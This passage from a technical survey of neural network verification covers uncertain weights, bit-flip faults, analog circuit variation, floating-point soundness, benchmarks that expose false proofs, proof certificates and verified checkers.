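The true minimum occurs at the input (1, 1), where z₂ is zero and the weight has no effect. In the exact formula, the last two terms cancel there. The replacement makes them independent, so the lower bound falls by 0.6. Affine layers, which are exact for zonotopes when the weights are fixed, now add errors. Networks also have far more weights than inputs, so giving each weight its own symbol is impractical for large networks.

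### A harder kind of problem

Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that exact verification becomes harder in principle when the weights can vary. The equations for each affine layer are then nonlinear because they contain products of unknowns.

The proof encodes such products in a network by fixing the input at 1 and multiplying it by an uncertain weight p, then by another uncertain weight q. The output is pq, and requiring it to equal 1 forces q to be 1/p. Combined with sums, these constraints can express any system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers defines a complexity class called ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

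Finding weights and an input that violate a property is ∃ℝ-complete even if the network has no ReLUs. If the weights are fixed, a linear program is enough to solve the problem for these networks. With variable weights, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows. Wurm concludes that no MILP encoding of reasonable size can solve it in general, unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

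This is again a worst-case result, and the proof allows some weights to appear in two places in the network. Wurm leaves open the case where only one parameter is uncertain.

### Bit flips in quantised networks

Hardware faults and deliberate attacks can flip bits in memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFAVerifier, which checks whether a quantised network stays robust after such a flip. By default, it assumes the fault affects only one parameter.

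In the paper's example, a 4-bit weight has the stored value −1, written 1111. Flipping one bit gives 7, −5, −3 or −2, depending on which bit flips. Each stored unit represents 1/7, so the weight can change from −0.14 to 1. For the input (1, 1), this changes the outputs from (0, −0.14) to (0, 1), which changes the label.

BFAVerifier has two stages. The first replaces the weight w with an interval, here from −5 to 7, and runs an extended version of DeepPoly called SymPoly. The output h of a ReLU is never negative, so if U is DeepPoly's upper bound on h, the product wh lies between −5U and 7U. One analysis covers every possible flip of that weight. Checking each combination of flipped bits separately would take 162 analyses for an 8-bit weight with up to four flips. SymPoly was up to 30 times as fast as checking them separately.

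The interval also contains values that no flip can produce, such as 0 and 5. BFAVerifier can divide it into smaller pieces to tighten the bounds. If some parameters remain undecided, the second stage lists the exact values in a MILP:

w = −1 + 8δ₁ − 4δ₂ − 2δ₃ − δ₄

Each δ is 0 or 1, and at most one of them can be 1. Linear inequalities can express the product of a δ and a bounded neuron value, so the MILP encoding is exact. This is consistent with Wurm's result because a flipped weight has only finitely many possible values.

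Zhang and colleagues tested MNIST networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and about 8,000 to 6 million parameters. For each network, they sampled up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. With SymPoly, they proved between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters safe, depending on the precision, the number of flipped bits and the size of the input region.

A network tolerates any single fault only if every parameter passes, and an attacker can choose the weakest one. These percentages therefore don't mean that the networks themselves are 95% to 99% safe. If 2% of the parameters in a network with 6 million were undecided, 120,000 would be left to check. Engineers can still use the result to limit special protection to the parameters without a proof.

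The method is less precise for convolutional networks, where one stored weight affects many neurons. It also works poorly for ordinary floating-point weights, because flipping one bit can turn 0.078 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing floating-point networks instead, since a single flip can nearly always compromise them.

### Analog circuits

Analog neural networks save energy by computing with electric currents, but small manufacturing differences change all their weights at once. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) found that two physical properties of the transistors explain most of this variation. They model each weight as a polynomial in these two properties, plus a small error term.

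The whole set of weights therefore needs only three noise symbols, and the polynomial zonotopes can keep the products of these symbols. For a convolutional MNIST network, the analysis took 3.4 seconds per image, while 1,000 simulations of the circuit took more than 23 hours. Fitting the model took another 12 minutes, but engineers can reuse the fitted model for other networks built from the same circuit.

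Verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that provably receive the correct label throughout the range, falls quickly as the range widens. The columns give the permitted variation in standard deviations:

| Network | No variation | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

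If the two properties vary independently, a range of one standard deviation for each covers only about 47% of the circuits produced. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues say the drop at three standard deviations occurs because the variation becomes too large for useful predictions, but the table alone cannot show how much of the drop comes from loose bounds.

The guarantee also depends on how well the polynomials describe the real circuit. At three standard deviations, the computed ranges contained 97.8% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs, so the proof does not cover a few of the simulated circuits.

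## How far a verifier's own answer can be trusted

A soundness theorem describes a method and assumes exact real arithmetic, but the verifier that implements the method rounds almost every result and may contain bugs. Users can easily check a counterexample, but they normally receive nothing to check when a verifier reports that a property holds.

### The effect of rounding

Networks and verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven, so near 100 million the available numbers are 8 apart. Suppose a margin is the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1:

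- Adding from left to right gives 0 + 1 = 1.
- Adding the last two terms first gives −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000. The total is then 0.

The margin is positive or zero depending on the order of addition. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and one rounding error is usually less than a ten-millionth of the value. But a neuron may add thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. The verifier's bounds can therefore be slightly too tight, and the running network's scores can differ slightly from those in the theorem.

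DeepZ guards against both problems. Singh and colleagues replace every coefficient in an affine form with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. They also add error terms, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

Rounding in the wrong direction can make the analysis unsound. If a neuron's input x lies between −2 and 1, DeepZ's ReLU rule gives λ = μ = 1/3. Rounding both to two decimal places gives 0.33, so the largest output the shape allows is 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.99. The true output at x = 1 is 1, so the shape leaves out a reachable value. Using the interval [0.33, 0.34] for both numbers gives an upper bound of 1.02, which is slightly loose but sound.

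Singh and colleagues note that the rival verifier Fast-Lin is not sound under floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on ordinary processors, but their claim does not cover graphics processors.

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab states that ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the MILP and LP solvers in RefineZono and RefinePoly. These solvers make rounding errors and tolerate tiny constraint violations, so their bounds may be slightly too tight. On the 9×200 MNIST network, about two thirds of RefineZono's certificates depend on a solver, because DeepZ alone could not prove them. Most are probably correct, because the errors are tiny compared with typical margins, but they lack the floating-point soundness guarantee that DeepZ's certificates have.

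Researchers have built networks on which a complete verifier gave a wrong verdict.

### Planting hidden counterexamples

Programming mistakes can cause much larger errors than rounding, and they can go unnoticed. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported a proof for every query in a benchmark of image transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

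In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a test for such false proofs that uses 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 input values and two classes. For each network, they chose ten random inputs and picked a point near the edge of the box around each. They trained the network to mislabel these points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. Then they ran two strong attacks and kept only the boxes in which neither found a counterexample, which left 206 of 260. Each network also has ten ordinary inputs, so developers cannot assume that every property fails.

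The table shows how often each verifier claimed to have proved one of the 206 false properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
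| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh and transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The last two tools do not support transformers, which account for 20 of the properties.

The errors are concentrated in a few networks. On one of them, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine false properties when it split neurons. The totals therefore depend on how many test networks use a faulty feature, so they do not estimate the error rate on ordinary networks.

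An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by its own width and gave wrong bounds without warning when it moved by a different distance. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Two leading verifiers had agreed on false proofs because they shared code, so agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it appears. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors arose in its interaction with the optimisation solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

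SoundnessBench can reveal only false proofs, and a verifier that times out produces no proof at all. PyRAT's clean result is therefore less impressive, because it proved 25% of the properties on the ordinary inputs of the simplest convolutional networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

All the SoundnessBench queries in the 2025 competition had counterexamples, according to the report by Kaulen and colleagues. A developer who knew this could have avoided every error on them by never claiming a proof. The 2026 description says only that some of the queries contain planted counterexamples.

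### Testing with networks known to be robust

The opposite error is a false counterexample, where the verifier reports that a robust network is not robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 225 queries, built in nine ways, whose answer should always be "robust".

One of them puts a layer in front of a large network that computes

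t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input x. If the permitted range of x lies between a and b, both ReLUs output zero and the result is always t. The network behind this layer then receives the same values for every permitted input, so its label cannot change, however large it is.

Another construction subtracts two ReLUs that share an input. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1), with s between −1 and 1. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is at least 0.5. A verifier that bounds the two separately combines the first's minimum of 0 with the second's maximum of 0.9 and gets a lower bound of −0.4. With many such pairs, a verifier has to split the problem into many cases or reason about the ReLUs jointly.

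Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per query:

| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexamples | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

About 4% of Marabou's definite answers were wrong, compared with 1% for NeuralSAT and nnenum. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some queries set ε to 0.999 times the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, so a tiny error can change the answer.

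Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 31 queries, the exact distance comes from a MILP solver, which itself rounds. For another 22, which use polynomial activation functions, the researchers searched each box numerically from 50 random starting points and found no change of label, which is good evidence of robustness but not a proof.

A separate set of queries, with ε just above the exact distance, exposed a more dangerous bug in a verifier that the paper does not name. One routine in this verifier kept only the result for the last rival class it checked. If an image of a 7 could be mistaken for a 1 but not for a 9, and the routine checked 9 last, it could report that the image was robust. The developers have fixed the bug.

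Some verifiers also include checks on their own results. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but the samples may not expose every error.

### Deciding who is right in the competition

VNN-COMP's organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample.

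Rounding makes it hard to define a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the smallest margin on the input set is 0.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could prove that the margin is always positive, another could submit the input with margin 0.00005 as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

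Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes network files. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the input does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

Under these rules, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results in the main track, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not measure false proofs alone. They may also omit false proofs of properties for which no tool found a counterexample.

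The competition's 3-SAT benchmark can reveal both kinds of error, because 50 of its formulas have a solution and 50 do not. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore scoring the tools against known answers like these.

### Proof certificates

Testing a verifier can expose bugs but cannot show that none remain. A verifier can instead supply a certificate with each proof for a much simpler program to check, so that the user has to trust only the checker. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

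Their example network computes z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = ReLU(−2z), with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate is a tree of cases, each of which ends in a contradiction:

1. If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But the input limits make it at least 2 − 1 = 1.
2. If the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, y is 0. But a counterexample needs y to be at least 0.25.
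3. If both are active, the value v entering the second neuron is at least 0. But the network's equations make it at most −2.

For the third case, the certificate contains a list of multipliers that tells the checker how to combine the equations. If u is the value entering the first neuron, the equations are:

- v + 2z = 0
- z − u = 0
- u − x₁ + x₂ = 0

Multiplying them by 1, −2 and −2 and adding the results eliminates z and u, which leaves v = −2x₁ + 2x₂. The input limits then give v ≤ −4 + 2 = −2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

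*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the checker must also confirm that the tree covers every case. If the verifier tightened any bounds, the certificate must justify those as well.

Certificates also protect against rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic. The solver that finds the multipliers can still round. If its rounding errors make them invalid, the check fails and the property stays unproved instead of being wrongly certified.

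On the ACAS Xu networks, producing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original query. The overhead may be higher on harder problems, because the certificate grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks.

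The method of Isac and colleagues works for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, but not for sigmoid or tanh. It also covers only what Marabou can prove, and on some networks Marabou proves less than α,β-CROWN. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

### Verifying the checker

A checker can have bugs too, but it may be small enough to prove correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes verified checkers built by AI agents, explains why this is so for checkers of SAT solvers' answers. For example, the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" cannot all be true. If x is false, the first clause requires y to be true, which makes the second false. If x is true, the third requires y to be true, which makes the fourth false. A certificate in the LRAT format lists the clauses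 in the order the checker uses them, so the checker doesn't have to search, which keeps its code short.

A checker for neural networks must handle arithmetic and read the network correctly. If it takes its equations from the verifier, and the verifier has misread a pooling layer, the certificate may be a valid proof about a different network from the one being verified.

### Checking an analysis before anyone uses it

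Certificates check one answer at a time, but ConstraintFlow, a programming language for verifiers like DeepZ, lets designers check the rules that produce every answer. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) wrote all of DeepPoly in 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing version.

The designer states what each neuron's bounds mean and gives a rule for each operation. ConstraintFlow then uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any values satisfy the bounds before the operation but violate them afterwards. If none do, the rule is sound.

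For example, DeepPoly's upper bound for an unstable ReLU is ux/(u − l) − ul/(u − l). If a programmer mistakenly adds the second term instead of subtracting it, the bound for l = −1 and u = 1 becomes 0.5x − 0.5. At x = 1 this gives 0, which is below the ReLU's actual output of 1. The researchers planted errors like this in several analyses, and ConstraintFlow detected all of them.

The table shows how long Z3 took to prove the correct rules:

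| Analysis | ReLU | Affine layer, up to 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 0.5 s | 15 minutes |
| RefineZono | 0.5 s | 6 minutes |
| DeepPoly | 1.0 s | 30 minutes |

Each rule needs to be proved only once, since the proof holds for a network with any number of such layers, but the check cannot yet handle sigmoid or tanh. It also covers only the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, so the C code in ERAN could still differ from them. In 2024, ConstraintFlow had no compiler to turn the rules into an efficient verifier. The check also assumes that each rule receives the right list of neurons, so it would probably have missed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

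### From the verified file to the running system

Even a perfect verifier proves a property of a network file, which it usually treats as a function on real numbers. The deployed system runs that file through other software, which may reorder additions, merge layers or use fewer digits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own reference runs, where ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline input may get a different verdict on another system.

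Engineers can allow for small differences between the running system and the exact network by proving a larger margin than they need. If they know that the running system's margins differ from the exact ones by at most 0.001, a proof that every exact margin exceeds 0.001 also covers the running system. Neither this extra margin nor DeepZ's outward rounding protects against a software bug or a processor fault. The extra margin also doesn't help if someone has altered the weights, which is the problem VerIDeep addresses.
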